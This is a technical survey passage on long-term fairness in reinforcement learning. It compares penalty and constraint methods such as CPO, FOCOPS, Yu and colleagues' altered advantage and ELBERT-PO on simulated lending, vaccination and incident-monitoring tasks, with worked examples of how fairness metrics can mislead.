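| Task | Reward at each step | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Incidents found − 0.25 × incidents missed | Largest gap between sites in: incidents found / (incidents + 1) |
| Lending | Change in the bank's cash | Gap between groups in the share of would-be repayers accepted |
| Vaccination | Share of people not infected | Gap between communities in: vaccinations / (new infections + 1) |

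The disparity measures use totals since the start of the episode. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* points out that constrained decision problems usually limit a cost that depends on the state, whereas fairness constraints compare statistics across groups. This difference is a problem here because the policy doesn't observe the totals being compared. In the lending task, it observes only the current applicant's score and group, which don't show whether the accumulated gap is above the tolerance or which group is behind. In the vaccination task, it observes who is infected but not how many doses each community has received.

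Yu and colleagues compared five kinds of agent: PPO without a fairness term, PPO with a disparity penalty in its reward, PPO with the altered advantage, CPO, and simple hand-designed rules.

**Monitoring.** An agent divides six units of attention between five sites. A site's incident rate rises by 0.1 if it gets no attention and falls by 0.1 for each unit it gets. All the PPO agents got more reward than a greedy rule that sends attention to the site where an incident is most likely. The PPO agents with the altered advantage and with the reward penalty performed about equally well. CPO scored poorly because the reward is for finding incidents, and CPO drove the incident rates to zero early on. An agent gets more reward if it lets some incidents happen, though a city would presumably prefer CPO's result.

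A harder version has ten sites, more than the agent can attend to at once. Putting all six units on one site lowers its rate by up to 0.6 but raises the other nine by 0.9 in total, so concentrating attention makes things worse overall. The greedy rule's performance collapsed. The altered advantage gave the highest reward overall, although CPO was ahead early in the episode and matched it on fairness. CPO took two to three times as long to train. The evaluation reward that Yu and colleagues report includes a fairness term, so the method's higher reward does not reflect only how well it finds incidents.

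**Lending.** Applicants have credit scores from 1 to 7, and group 2 starts with a lower average. The fairest agent was a rule that equalises the two groups' acceptance rates among applicants who would repay, but Yu and colleagues had given it the true score distributions and repayment probabilities. Without that information, PPO with the altered advantage earned more than this rule and was nearly as fair. CPO was among the fairest agents but made no profit.

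All the agents with fairness terms except CPO earned more than PPO without one. This is surprising because a fairness term cannot raise the highest achievable profit. Yu and colleagues observe that profit rose roughly with the number of loans, and suggest that the more profitable agents were more willing to take risks. If so, PPO without a fairness term had not found the best policy for long-run profit, and the comparison does not show that fairness can be achieved without reducing profit.

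In the vaccination task, the agent can give one dose per step for 20 steps in a network of 34 karate club members. An infected person passes the disease to each neighbour with probability 0.5 per step. The PPO agents did better than policies that vaccinated people at random or started with the best-connected. The agents trained with the reward penalty and with the altered advantage were equally fair, but those with the reward penalty earned slightly more reward. CPO earned the lowest reward of all but was again among the fairest.

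The vaccination measure can reward the wrong outcome. Suppose community 1 has had six doses and one new infection, and community 2 has had two doses and none. The measure divides doses by new infections plus one, so the ratios are 3 and 2. One more infection in community 1 lowers its ratio to 2 and closes the gap. Doses given to people who are already immune count too, so an agent can also close a gap by wasting vaccine.

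In all three tasks, an agent that does nothing has a disparity of zero, because every ratio is zero if it monitors no site, lends to nobody or vaccinates nobody. This may help explain why CPO was fair but unproductive in lending and vaccination, since its recovery step lowers disparity however much reward is lost. A limit on disparity needs to be combined with either a reward strong enough to discourage inaction or a separate minimum level of service.

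### Choosing a weight or choosing a limit

Yu and colleagues object to penalties in the reward because somebody has to choose the weight, and critics can ask whether that choice built a questionable trade-off into the policy. The same objection applies to their own method, which alters the advantage instead. The reward penalty needed a tolerance and one weight per task (10 for monitoring, 2 for lending and 0.1 for vaccination). The altered advantage needs a tolerance and three weights, which also differ by task (0.05, 0.32 and 0.63 for monitoring, but 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for lending). In lending and vaccination, Yu and colleagues also rescaled each term before weighting it, so a weight of 0.5 does not correspond to any fixed amount of profit per unit of disparity.

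They also argue that constrained methods such as CPO only reduce violations in the long run and cannot ensure fairness after a realistic amount of training. This is a reasonable practical concern, but CPO at least has a bound, however loose, on the violation after each update, while the altered advantage has no such bound.

Somebody must also choose a limit, but a regulator can state it in terms that applicants understand, such as an average gap of at most five percentage points, without knowing the bank's profits. The multiplier then shows how much profit the bank would lose per unit if the limit were tightened slightly. With a penalty, the regulator sets the cost per unit of disparity, and the optimisation determines the size of the gap.

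The choice between a penalty and a limit also determines who bears the risk of misjudging the bank's profits. Suppose a bank earns an extra px − 5x² from a policy with disparity x. If p = 3, the bank chooses x = 0.1 under either a penalty of 2 per unit of disparity or a limit of 0.1. If p turns out to be 5, the bank under the penalty chooses x = 0.3, so the disadvantaged group faces three times the expected disparity. Under the limit, disparity stays at 0.1 and the bank forgoes more profit, as the multiplier (the marginal profit from relaxing the limit) rises from 2 to 4.

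A penalty has the practical advantage of still balancing reward and fairness when no policy can meet the limit, as can happen with qualification rates. In that case, CPO would keep taking recovery steps without regard to reward. A penalty weight may also be easier to defend than a limit for decisions where unfairness has a rough monetary equivalent.

Fixed penalties remain common, and R-TD3's rising schedule is one example. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) subtracts β_C × C² from the PPO objective, where C is the difference between the groups' average gains in qualification over an episode. The squared penalty is weak near zero, so it generally leaves a gap. If each unit of gap is worth p to the lender, the best policy has C = p/(2β_C). With β_C = 10, the gap is 0.05 for p = 1 and 0.10 for p = 2, so choosing β_C to achieve a given gap requires knowing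 p.

Lear and Zhang's measure compares gains in qualifications rather than levels, so two groups can satisfy it while the original difference between them persists. Because they require gains to add up over successive steps, the measure depends only on where people start and finish, and a rise followed by an equal fall counts as no gain.

*Position* (2025), subtitled *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, takes the side of constraints for machine learning more widely.

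### Newer comparisons

Recent experiments do not settle which approach works better for fairness. In a simulated college-admissions task, *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) found that only two of the methods tested admitted equal numbers from both groups while still accepting most qualified applicants. One was the paper's own method, which changes the rewards and dynamics the agent learns from so that an ordinary algorithm produces fair decisions. The other was ELBERT-PO, which is based on ratios of totals.

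The 2026 experiments in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* include Yu and colleagues' altered advantage and FOCOPS, a constrained method that avoids some of CPO's computationally heavy matrix calculations. In lending, the average gap in equal opportunity was 0.37 for the altered advantage, 0.41 for FOCOPS and 0.38 for PPO without any fairness term. Both fairness methods had repayment data only for accepted applicants, among whom this gap is always zero, so they had no measured gap to correct. The results are therefore not a real test of either method.

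With the missing labels supplied, Yu and colleagues' method reduced the gap to the target of 0.05. The lender's resources then grew from 1,000 to 1,157 instead of 1,627, a loss of about three quarters of the profit. Even with full labels, the method missed the target in the other two tasks, with gaps of 0.08 in bail decisions and 0.12 in school admissions. No version of FOCOPS received the full labels, so it is unclear from these results whether an explicit constraint would have come closer to the target.

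The same experiments suggest that constrained methods need not be much slower to train. Training took 10.7 minutes with FOCOPS and 7.8 with the altered advantage in lending, 9.3 and 8.8 in bail decisions, and 12.1 and 13.1 in school admissions, where FOCOPS was faster.

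## Equal total returns for different groups

A bank can limit the gap between the groups' total rewards, as the 2019 loan model did with loan offers, instead of the sum of the yearly gaps. Yearly gaps in opposite directions then cancel, as in this four-year example.

| Year | Group 1's acceptance rate | Group 2's acceptance rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
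| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

The groups' totals are equal, so the bank passes even the strictest limit on the gap between them. But the yearly gaps add up to 0.8, which gives a total fairness score of 3.2 and fails a cumulative constraint with c = 3.5. Discounting only partly prevents the yearly gaps from cancelling out in the totals. With a discount factor of 0.9, group 1 is ahead by 0.09 because it had its good years first.

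The cancellation is easier to accept if the same people apply in all four years, because each person can then expect 2.6 loans regardless of group.

### Fair returns while the bank is learning

The people in the model of Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, stay for the whole episode, which makes totals a more natural measure. Each person belongs to a group that the bank can observe and that never changes. Groups can start from different credit scores and respond differently to the same decision. If J_z(π) is the expected total reward of a person in group z, the constraint is

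|J_i(π) − J_j(π)| ≤ ε, for every pair of groups i and j

In the lending example, as in the 2019 loan model, the bank maximises its own profit and an applicant's reward is the number of loans they receive. If ε = 1, the average member of one group may therefore get at most one more loan over ten rounds than the average member of another.

For equal opportunity, Satija and colleagues apply the limit only to qualified people. But they make qualification part of the fixed group label, so nobody can become qualified during an episode, even though such changes are one of the main reasons to study long-term fairness.

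If the bank knows the transition model, it can solve the problem with a linear program over occupancy measures. If not, it needs a starting policy π₀ whose gap ε₀ it knows to be below ε. In the lending example, the bank can approve everyone, which gives a gap of zero. It then does the following before each episode:

1. It estimates rewards and transitions from past counts, and works out a high and a low estimate of each group's return.
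2. For every pair of groups, it subtracts the low estimate for one from the high estimate for the other, in both directions. The larger result is the worst gap that the data allow.
3. If the worst gap for π₀ itself is above (ε + ε₀)/2, it uses π₀ again to collect more data.
4. Otherwise, it considers all policies whose worst gap is at most ε, and picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of its own return.

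Suppose a policy has estimated group returns of 6.0 and 5.4, each uncertain by 0.3, and the allowed gap is ε = 1. The worst gap is 6.3 − 5.1 = 1.2, so the bank may not use the policy yet. The method needs a high estimate for one group and a low one for the other because low estimates for both would give a gap of only 0.6. Once the uncertainty falls to 0.2, the worst gap is 1.0 and the bank may use the policy.

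With probability at least 1 − δ, no episode violates the constraint, and regret grows as √K over K episodes. But the proof uses very large margins for error. With two groups, ten credit scores, two actions, ten rounds, ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and 100 billion planned episodes, the formula requires the bank to lend to everyone until it has seen each combination of group and score about 2.5 billion times in every round. This takes about 50 billion applicants if they are spread evenly across the combinations.

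In a lending simulation, the method almost never violated the fairness constraint, and its regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes. This held whether the disadvantaged group made up 10, 50 or 90 per cent of applicants. A simpler learner that treated its estimates as exact had very low regret but violated the constraint many times.

### Robots of different sizes

For problems with too many states to count, Satija and colleagues give each group its own neural network and update one network at a time. The other groups' returns stay fixed during each update, so any change in a gap comes only from the updated group's return. A trust region limits the size of each update, as in constrained policy optimisation. The researchers tried two practical versions, one based on FOCOPS and one with a learned Lagrange multiplier. Only the FOCOPS version has an approximate bound on how far the gap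 can exceed ε.

The groups in the experiments were simulated robots with different bodies. One task was to run, and it had three groups: one with a standard body, one with feet twice the usual size, and one with ten times the usual friction. With ε = 10,000, the limit was too high to exceed, and both fair methods did nearly as well as ordinary PPO. With ε = 1,000, PPO exceeded the limit, while both fair methods stayed within it throughout training.

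In the other task, small and large agents had to find their way through a maze, and the small ones could take a shortcut through a narrow opening. Each step reduced the return by 0.05 and reaching the goal added 1, so a limit of ε = 0.5 on the gap between the groups' average returns let the small agents arrive about ten steps sooner on average. The initial random policy already exceeded this limit, because small agents moving at random found the goal faster. This violated the theory's assumption that the starting policy is fair, but both methods later brought the gap below 0.5 and kept it there.

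They did this partly by holding the small agents back. The small agents' performance dipped until the large ones had learned to reach the goal consistently. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint can penalise the better-off group without helping anyone, and warn against using it where that would be inappropriate. They suggest changing the environment instead, which in the maze might mean widening the narrow opening.

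### A minimum for every group

A minimum return for each group avoids this problem. Suppose policy X gives the groups returns of 8 and 5, and policy Y gives them 5 and 5. A gap limit of 1 allows X at most a third of the time, even though group 2 gets 5 under both policies. A minimum of 5 allows X all the time. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) uses constraints of this kind, partly because maximizing the lowest return leaves no group worse off than equal returns would.

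Minimums also help when there are many groups, because they require fewer constraints. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as sex or having a disability, divide people into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Limiting the gap between every pair of combinations takes 523,776 constraints, while setting a minimum for each combination takes 1,024. Checking each attribute separately can miss unequal treatment of these combinations. If a bank accepts all young men and older women but rejects all young women and older men, and the four groups are equally common, then men, women, young people and older people each have an acceptance rate of 50 per cent.

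Even 1,024 constraints are too many to handle one by one in a large problem, and each further attribute doubles the number. Eaton and colleagues treat the problem as a repeated game between a learner, who chooses a policy, and a regulator, who looks for the group furthest below the minimum. If every group meets the minimum, the regulator does nothing. Otherwise, it puts a weight C on the worst-off group z, and the learner solves an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the reward

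r + C × (r × [1 if the state belongs to z, otherwise 0] − α/H)

where α is the minimum total. The final policy is a random mixture of the learner's choices. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* does something similar for single decisions: this 2025 paper learns from past records and gives more weight to the rewards of the group that is doing worse.

Eaton and colleagues assume that the regulator has a fast method for finding the worst group, so it doesn't have to list them all. The guarantee then depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm. Because of other terms, though, the guarantee for small state spaces requires at least 2 trillion rounds of the game for ten states, C = 25 and a tolerance of 0.1, and the learner has to solve a full reinforcement-learning problem in each round. The experiments used a simpler version, in which both players respond to the average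 of the other's past choices. It converges eventually, but nobody has proved a useful limit on how long that takes.

In the experiment, an agent moved around a small network whose nodes fell into three groups. Each step at a node earned 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 for that node's group. Without constraints, the agent went to a 0.3 node and stayed there. When each group was required to average at least 0.04 per step, all three did so after a few iterations.

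To meet this minimum, the agent has to spend 40 per cent of its time in the poorest group and 20 per cent in the middle one, which leaves 40 per cent for the richest. This lowers the average reward from 0.30 to 0.20, even ignoring travel time. The three groups didn't overlap, so the experiment did not test the feature that sets the method apart.

A group's total in this model includes only the reward the agent earns in that group's states, so small groups have small totals. If an agent divided its time equally among 1,024 separate groups and earned at most 1 per step, the highest minimum that every group could meet would be about 0.001 per step. Eaton and colleagues note that each group can have its own minimum.

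The result is a mixture of policies, so some of them may leave a group far below the minimum while others make up for it. The proposed remedy replaces each shortfall with max(0, shortfall), but the formula does this after averaging over the mixture. A mixture that gives a group 0 half the time and 0.08 otherwise averages 0.04 and still passes. To prevent this, the regulator would have to clip each policy's shortfall before averaging.

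### Making the groups look alike to the learner

Sometimes no policy can make returns equal. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with two states that nobody can leave. One state gives a reward in every round and the other gives none. If group 1 starts in the first state and group 2 in the second, no decision can change the gap between their returns.

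For less extreme cases, they prove that the gap between discounted returns is at most

(reward difference + R × policy difference + difference in state visits) / (1 − γ)

The reward difference is the largest difference between the groups' rewards for the same state and action, and R is the largest possible reward. The policy difference measures how differently the decision-maker treats the groups in the same state. If rewards and treatment are identical, only the difference in state visits remains. A recommender could then equalise returns by leading both groups through similar states.

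Chi and colleagues omit the division by 1 − γ when they simplify the bound for this case, but their own example shows that it is needed. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 0.1 per round, the groups' returns are 1 and 0, a difference of 1, while the difference in visits, measured by the reward it produces, is only 0.1.

Their algorithm converts each user's history into a list of numbers, called features, with a separate neural network for each group. A shared network uses these features to estimate the long-run value of each recommendation. Training alternates between making the estimates accurate and making the two groups' features similarly distributed. To avoid harming the group with the lower return, the step that aligns the distributions changes only the features of the group with the higher return.

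However, the bound concerns the states that people reach, whereas the algorithm aligns features. Because each group has its own network, the algorithm could give satisfied users in one group the same features as dissatisfied users in the other. The features would then match perfectly, but the gap in satisfaction would remain.

The experiments used film and book ratings, with groups defined by sex or age. Each simulated user received 32 recommendations. Aligning the features more often reduced the gap between the groups' returns but lowered the overall return. Chi and colleagues also tried constrained policy optimisation, but its training didn't converge, and they left out the results. They suspect that the changing gap in rewards was too hard to estimate.

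*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* changes the decision process from which the agent learns. A bisimulation metric measures how differently two states behave. The distance between two states is usually defined as the difference in their immediate rewards plus γ times the distance between the states likely to follow. When γ = 0.9, two applicants whose rewards differ by 0.1 in every round are at a distance of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Their returns can differ by at most this distance.

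The changes bring comparable members of different groups closer by this measure. But the original rewards and dynamics still apply to real applicants, so a small distance in the adjusted problem does not by itself guarantee a small gap among them.

### Equal totals with different causes

The gap between two groups' returns may come from their starting positions, from the bank's decisions, or from an environment that works differently for each group. The table shows four made-up banks. Each number is group 1's advantage over group 2.

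| Source of the advantage | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C | Bank D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting positions | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Environment | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Bank's decisions | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total gap | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A constraint on totals treats A and B alike, although B favours group 2 to offset a disadvantage elsewhere. It also treats C and D alike, although only D's decisions created the gap. A regulator might reasonably want D to stop discriminating but hesitate to make C compensate for something it didn't cause. The constraint on summed gaps has the same limitation, since it doesn't distinguish between causes either.

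Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, try to separate these causes. (This is not the team that developed the stepwise algorithm.) They ask how group 2's rewards would change if the environment treated its members as it treats group 1, while their states and the decisions about them stayed the same. This is the direct effect of group membership. It can be estimated from ordinary records:

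direct effect = Σ [ E(R | group 1, s, a) − E(R | group 2, s, a) ] × P(s, a | group 2), summed over all s and a

Suppose the bank lends to everyone, and 60 per cent of group 2 but only 20 per cent of group 1 have low scores. A loan is worth 2 to a low scorer and 5 to a high scorer in group 2, and 1 more to anyone in group 1 with the same score. The average reward is 3.2 in group 2 and 5.4 in group 1. Group 2 would average 4.2 if it kept its own scores but had group 1's payoffs. The direct effect is therefore 1, and the remaining 1.2 of the gap comes from the difference in scores.

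Applying the same formula to the next state shows whether scores respond differently to the same decision. Deng and colleagues say an environment has dynamics fairness if group membership does not directly influence the reward or the next state.

The second check, on the next state, is essential because the direct effect on reward can be zero in every round while the gap keeps growing. This can happen when refusals lower scores only in group 2, as they sometimes do in the lending simulation of Satija and colleagues. The decomposition then attributes the gap to differences in states, even though the environment produced those differences. The second check reveals this problem but doesn't measure how much of the total gap is due to it.

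The size of the direct effect also depends on whose circumstances are held fixed. In one of the paper's test models, the probability of a reward is a logistic function of group, state and action, each with a coefficient of 3. When the constant term is zero, the gap is 0.50. With the disadvantaged group's circumstances held fixed, the direct effect is 0.45, so the environment appears to cause nine-tenths of the gap. The direct effect falls to 0.002 with the advantaged group's circumstances, because people in those circumstances are almost certain to get the reward whatever their group.

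A direct effect of zero doesn't prove that the environment is fair, because effects in different states can cancel. If being in group 1 adds 1 to the reward at low scores and subtracts 1 at high scores, the average may be zero. The estimate also assumes that the recorded state includes everything relevant. If group 2 carries more debt and the bank doesn't record debt, part of the effect of debt will look like a direct effect of group membership.

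### Planning with knowledge of the cause

Deng and colleagues use these estimates in a planning algorithm called InsightFair. It learns a model of the environment and checks the model for dynamics fairness. If the environment seems fair and the groups are in similar states, the algorithm treats them the same. Otherwise, it can choose different actions for each group. In both cases, it subtracts a fixed-weight penalty for the predicted gap in returns, but this does not guarantee a limit on the gap.

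They argue that an unfair environment mathematically justifies treating groups differently. The mathematics supports only the narrower conclusion that equal treatment may leave a gap in such an environment. Whether the bank should be the one to close that gap is a moral and legal question.

The detection method was tested on 64 versions of a task in which an agent sends resources to two sites with incidents such as rat infestations. The estimated direct effect was close to zero when the environment gave neither site an advantage, and it grew with the size of the advantage. In unfair environments, InsightFair considerably reduced the gap between the sites and earned slightly less reward than a planner without a fairness term. A planner that aimed for equal states also reduced the gap, but it lost more reward because it held back the better-off site.

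In a lending simulation, InsightFair had the smallest gap between the two groups of the planners tested, and a comparable return. A planner that had to treat both groups identically did worst. But each group's reward was the interest the bank earned on that group's loans, minus the cost of defaults. The gap in well-being that the paper reports was therefore a gap in the bank's profits from the two groups, which is weak evidence of how borrowers fared.

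### Who benefits from a loan

Lear and Zhang decompose the gap in qualification gains rather than in rewards, and compare the bank's policy with one that refuses everybody. They split each group's total gain into three parts:

- The **direct part** is the immediate benefit of each loan compared with a refusal, added up over the states people reach under the bank's policy.
- The **delayed part** arises because lending moves people into states where their qualifications would change differently even without another loan.
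- The **environmental part** is the gain people would have made if the bank had never lent to anyone.

Subtracting one group's parts from the other's splits the gap in the same way. Lear and Zhang call the last difference "spurious", but it is a real difference between the groups and is misleading only as evidence about the bank's policy.

The direct part is related to benefit fairness, which requires in every round that people who would benefit equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. If the people the bank meets in both groups have the same distribution of benefits, this rule makes the direct gap zero. Otherwise, benefit fairness can conflict with closing the gap. Suppose a loan would raise qualifications by 10 for half of group 1 and a fifth of group 2, and would do nothing for the rest. A bank that lends to everyone who would benefit satisfies benefit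 fairness, but the average direct gains are 5 for group 1 and 2 for group 2. The bank can equalise them only by refusing 60 per cent of the people in group 1 whom a loan would help.

Lear and Zhang therefore added a second penalty to their objective, for unequal treatment of people with similar benefits. They tested versions with and without this penalty in three lending simulations. Two used repayment probabilities fitted to data from different lenders. In the third, both groups started with the same scores, but the disadvantaged group's scores were more likely to drift downwards whatever the bank did.

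Both versions had smaller gaps in qualification gains than three earlier methods, including the altered advantage of Yu and colleagues. Lear and Zhang say this is unsurprising because only their methods were trained to reduce that gap. The version without the second penalty earned profits close to those of the earlier methods. Adding the penalty tended to lower profits, and it reduced the gap further in the first setting but made little difference in the other two. Training changed the direct part much more than the delayed part, so most of the improvement came from who received loans and how much those loans helped immediately.

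These results depend on how the researchers measured gains. They used the change in the cube of the credit score, reasoning that progress is harder at higher levels. Before rescaling, a rise from 1 to 2 counts as 7 and a rise from 6 to 7 counts as 127, so equal steps in two groups can produce a large gap. The cube also makes risky loans look helpful. For a borrower with a score of 2, repayment adds 19 and default subtracts 7, so a loan counts as beneficial on average if the chance of repayment is above 27 per cent. Most borrowers just above that level would default and end up with a lower score.

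Lear and Zhang also offer a version that counts the groups' starting difference as part of the gap, so the disadvantaged group has to gain more to catch up. In the two settings with unequal starting scores, both variants of the method brought the groups' score distributions closer together than the earlier methods did. Calculating the starting difference requires estimating what each person's qualifications would have been in the other group, and assumes that no hidden factor influences both group membership and qualifications.

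## Dividing totals instead of adding up gaps

An acceptance rate is an average, so adding up yearly rates, or the gaps between them, ignores how many people each rate covers. A year with two qualified applicants counts as much as a year with two hundred. Xu, Deng and colleagues object to summed gaps for this reason in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023). In the following made-up example, "qualified" means the applicant would repay.

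| | Group 1: qualified | Accepted | Rate | Group 2: qualified | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | 4 | 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Year 2 | 200 | 180 | 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 0.9 |
| Both years | 220 | 184 | 0.84 | 220 | 58 | 0.26 |

Each group's yearly rates add up to 1.1. The gap is zero in both years, so the total fairness score is 2, the highest possible. Yet over the two years the bank has accepted 84 per cent of group 1's qualified applicants and 26 per cent of group 2's.

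In a more extreme example from Xu and colleagues, the blue group has one applicant in the first round and 100 in the second, while the red group has 100 and then one. The bank refuses everyone in the first round and accepts everyone in the second, so the gap is zero in both rounds. If it had instead given the red group's only loan to one of that group's 100 first-round applicants, the gaps would have been 0.01 and 1. A bank that limits the sum of the gaps therefore has a reason to prefer a person who applies when few others in their group do. Xu and colleagues call this temporal discrimination.

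### The benefit rate

Their alternative is called Equal Long-term Benefit Rate, or ELBERT. In each round, a group has a demand, such as the number of its qualified applicants, and receives a supply, such as the number of those applicants whom the bank accepts. Let S_z be the expected discounted total supply to group z under a policy, and N_z its expected discounted total demand. The group's benefit rate is

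B_z = S_z / N_z

and the constraint is that the highest and lowest benefit rates differ by at most δ. The choice of supply and demand determines which fairness criterion the constraint extends.

| Criterion | Supply | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Accepted applicants | All applicants |
| Equal opportunity | Accepted applicants who would repay | All applicants who would repay |
| Accuracy parity | Correct decisions | All decisions |

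Equalised odds needs two ratios per group, one for qualified people and one for the rest. If there is only one round, the benefit rate equals that round's ordinary rate, so the constraint reduces to the static criterion.

The definition divides one expectation by another, so runs with more demand get more weight. Suppose a bank accepts 9 of 10 qualified applicants in half of all runs and 9 of 90 in the other half. The average of the two rates is 0.5, but the benefit rate is 18/100 = 0.18.

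### Equal treatment at different times

In the table, the bank treated the two groups identically in each year. Group 2 did worse because most of its members applied in the year when the bank was strict. Leaving aside discounting and randomness, the gap in benefit rates splits into two parts:

B₁ − B₂ = Σ w₁ₜ (r₁ₜ − r₂ₜ) + Σ (w₁ₜ − w₂ₜ) r₂ₜ, summed over rounds t

Here r is a group's acceptance rate in a round and w is the share of the group's total demand that falls in that round. The first sum measures unequal treatment within rounds and is zero in the example. The second measures differences in the timing of demand and accounts for the whole gap of 0.57.

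Whether this gap is unfair depends on why the bank was strict in year 1, but Xu and colleagues count it as bias without considering the cause. If the bank tightened its rules knowing that group 2 was about to apply, it disadvantaged the group, and the yearly gaps do not show this. The case against the bank is much weaker if a credit shortage forced it to refuse most people. To equalise the benefit rates without refusing anyone else in group 1, the bank would have had to accept all 20 qualified members of group 2 in year 2 and 164 of the 200 in year 1, which is 82 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for group 1 that year.

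A bank could also weight each year's gap by the number of people it covers. Years with fewer people would then count less, but the total gap in the example would still be zero.

The objection is weak when demand is constant. If each group's number of applicants stays the same from year to year, the gap in demographic-parity benefit rates, without discounting, is at most the average yearly gap. Meeting the cumulative constraint with H = 10 and c = 9 would then keep the gap in benefit rates at or below 0.1. Under equal opportunity, however, demand is the number of qualified people, and a bank's lending can change that number a great deal.

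The benefit rate can also be the more lenient measure, because gaps in opposite directions cancel, as they do for total returns. With equal numbers of applicants each year, both groups in the earlier four-year example have a benefit rate of 0.65.

### Why a ratio does not fit the standard problem

S_z and N_z are both expected totals, but their ratio, the benefit rate, is not. One extra acceptance raises the rate by 0.1 if the group's total demand is 10 and by 0.001 if it is 1,000, so the rate cannot be calculated by giving each acceptance a fixed score and adding up the scores. The rate therefore has no Bellman equation, and the usual methods for constrained Markov decision processes do not apply directly.

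Mixing policies also stops being safe. Suppose two policies each give both groups equal rates.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 of 100 = 0.20 | 2 of 10 = 0.20 | 0 |
| Y | 8 of 10 = 0.80 | 80 of 100 = 0.80 | 0 |
| X or Y with equal probability | 28 of 110 = 0.25 | 82 of 110 = 0.75 | 0.49 |

When the constraint limits an expected total, a mixture of two fair policies is always fair, which is why randomising removed the duality gap in the earlier lending example. That argument fails here unless demand is the same under every policy. In that case, N_z is constant and the constraint is an ordinary limit on the difference between two scaled totals, as in the 2019 loan model.

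When demand does vary, a standard solver can still be used if someone fixes the range in which the rates must lie. Both rates are between ρ and ρ + δ exactly when, for each group,

S_z − ρN_z ≥ 0 and S_z − (ρ + δ)N_z ≤ 0

These are limits on expected totals, so a bank with a known transition model and a small state space could solve a linear program for each of, say, 100 values of ρ and keep the best policy. Xu and colleagues instead derive the gradient of the ratio, an approach that also works for large problems.

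### From the quotient rule to an advantage

For two groups, they maximise

J(π) = V_r(π) − αb², with b = B₁ − B₂

where V_r is the discounted return and α is a fixed weight. By the quotient rule, the gradient of a benefit rate with respect to the policy's parameters is

∇(S/N) = ∇S/N − S∇N/N² = (1/N) [ ∇S − B∇N ]

Both gradients on the right are of a familiar kind. In policy-gradient methods, the gradient of an expected total is the expectation of ∇log π(a | s) multiplied by an advantage. Supply and demand have advantages, A_S and A_N, just as reward does. Since the gradient of −αb² is −2αb∇b, the whole gradient of J has the standard form with the following advantage in place of the usual one:

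A_fair = A_r − 2αb [ (A_S1 − B₁A_N1)/N₁ − (A_S2 − B₂A_N2)/N₂ ]

Suppose the bank accepts 80 of 100 qualified people in group 1 and 20 of 50 in group 2. The rates are 0.8 and 0.4, so b = 0.4. A loan to a member of group 2 is expected to add 1 to the group's total supply and 0.5 to its later demand, because it improves the borrower's record. This raises the group's rate by about (1 − 0.4 × 0.5)/50 = 0.016 and adds 2α × 0.4 × 0.016 = 0.0128α to the loan's advantage. With α = 100, the fairness term outweighs a loss of up to 1.28 in return.

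The resulting algorithm, ELBERT-PO, is PPO with this advantage. It accounts for effects over the rest of the episode, whereas the altered advantage of Yu and colleagues covers only one step ahead. The advantage uses current totals estimated from a batch of episodes, so the policy does not have to observe a running gap. But the algorithm has to estimate two extra value functions for each group. In the 2026 experiments of *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, ELBERT-PO took about 1.8 times as long to train as plain PPO.

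With more than two groups, the gap depends only on the best-off and worst-off groups, and these can change abruptly during training. Xu and colleagues therefore replace the maximum and minimum with smooth versions that depend on every group. For M groups and a smoothing parameter β, the smoothed gap exceeds the true one by at most 2 log(M)/β. With five groups and β = 20, this bound is 0.16.

### A penalty without a threshold

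The original problem has a limit δ, but ELBERT-PO does not use it. The penalty weight α stays fixed during training, even when the gap is too large. Xu and colleagues chose values of α ranging from 10 in one vaccination task to 200,000 in lending. Raising α generally reduced the gap, but in some tasks the gap grew again when α was very large, perhaps because training became unstable.

ELBERT-PO does not need a transition model, but it used between 2 and 20 million steps of experience in these experiments, which in practice means it needs a simulator. It also needs to observe supply and demand in every round. Under equal opportunity, that includes knowing which refused applicants would have repaid.

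### The 2023 experiments

Xu and colleagues tested ELBERT-PO on the lending, vaccination and monitoring tasks that Yu and colleagues had used. They compared it with plain PPO, PPO with a fairness penalty in its reward, and PPO with the altered advantage. In the original vaccination and monitoring tasks, all the fairness methods ended with almost the same small gap. In monitoring, even PPO without a fairness term had a gap of only about 0.05.

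The researchers then made both tasks harder. Recovered people could become susceptible again with probability 0.2. The monitoring agent had 30 units of attention instead of 6, but incident rates rose much faster than attention could lower them.

- In lending, which they did not change, ELBERT-PO had a gap of 0.02, compared with 0.16 for plain PPO and more than 0.08 for the other two methods.
- In the harder vaccination task, its gap was 0.01 and its reward equalled that of plain PPO. The reward penalty achieved the same gap with a much lower reward.
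- In the harder monitoring task, it had both the smallest gap and the highest reward.

The two harder tasks are weaker evidence than the lending result, because the researchers designed them after the methods had performed similarly on the original versions. Plain PPO evidently missed the best policy in monitoring, as it had in the earlier lending comparison.

### Later tests

ELBERT-PO has since served mainly as a baseline, and the researchers whose measures it was meant to replace appear not to have published a reply. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* provided an independent test in 2024. It measures the share of qualified applicants accepted over a whole episode, which is the undiscounted benefit rate for equal opportunity.

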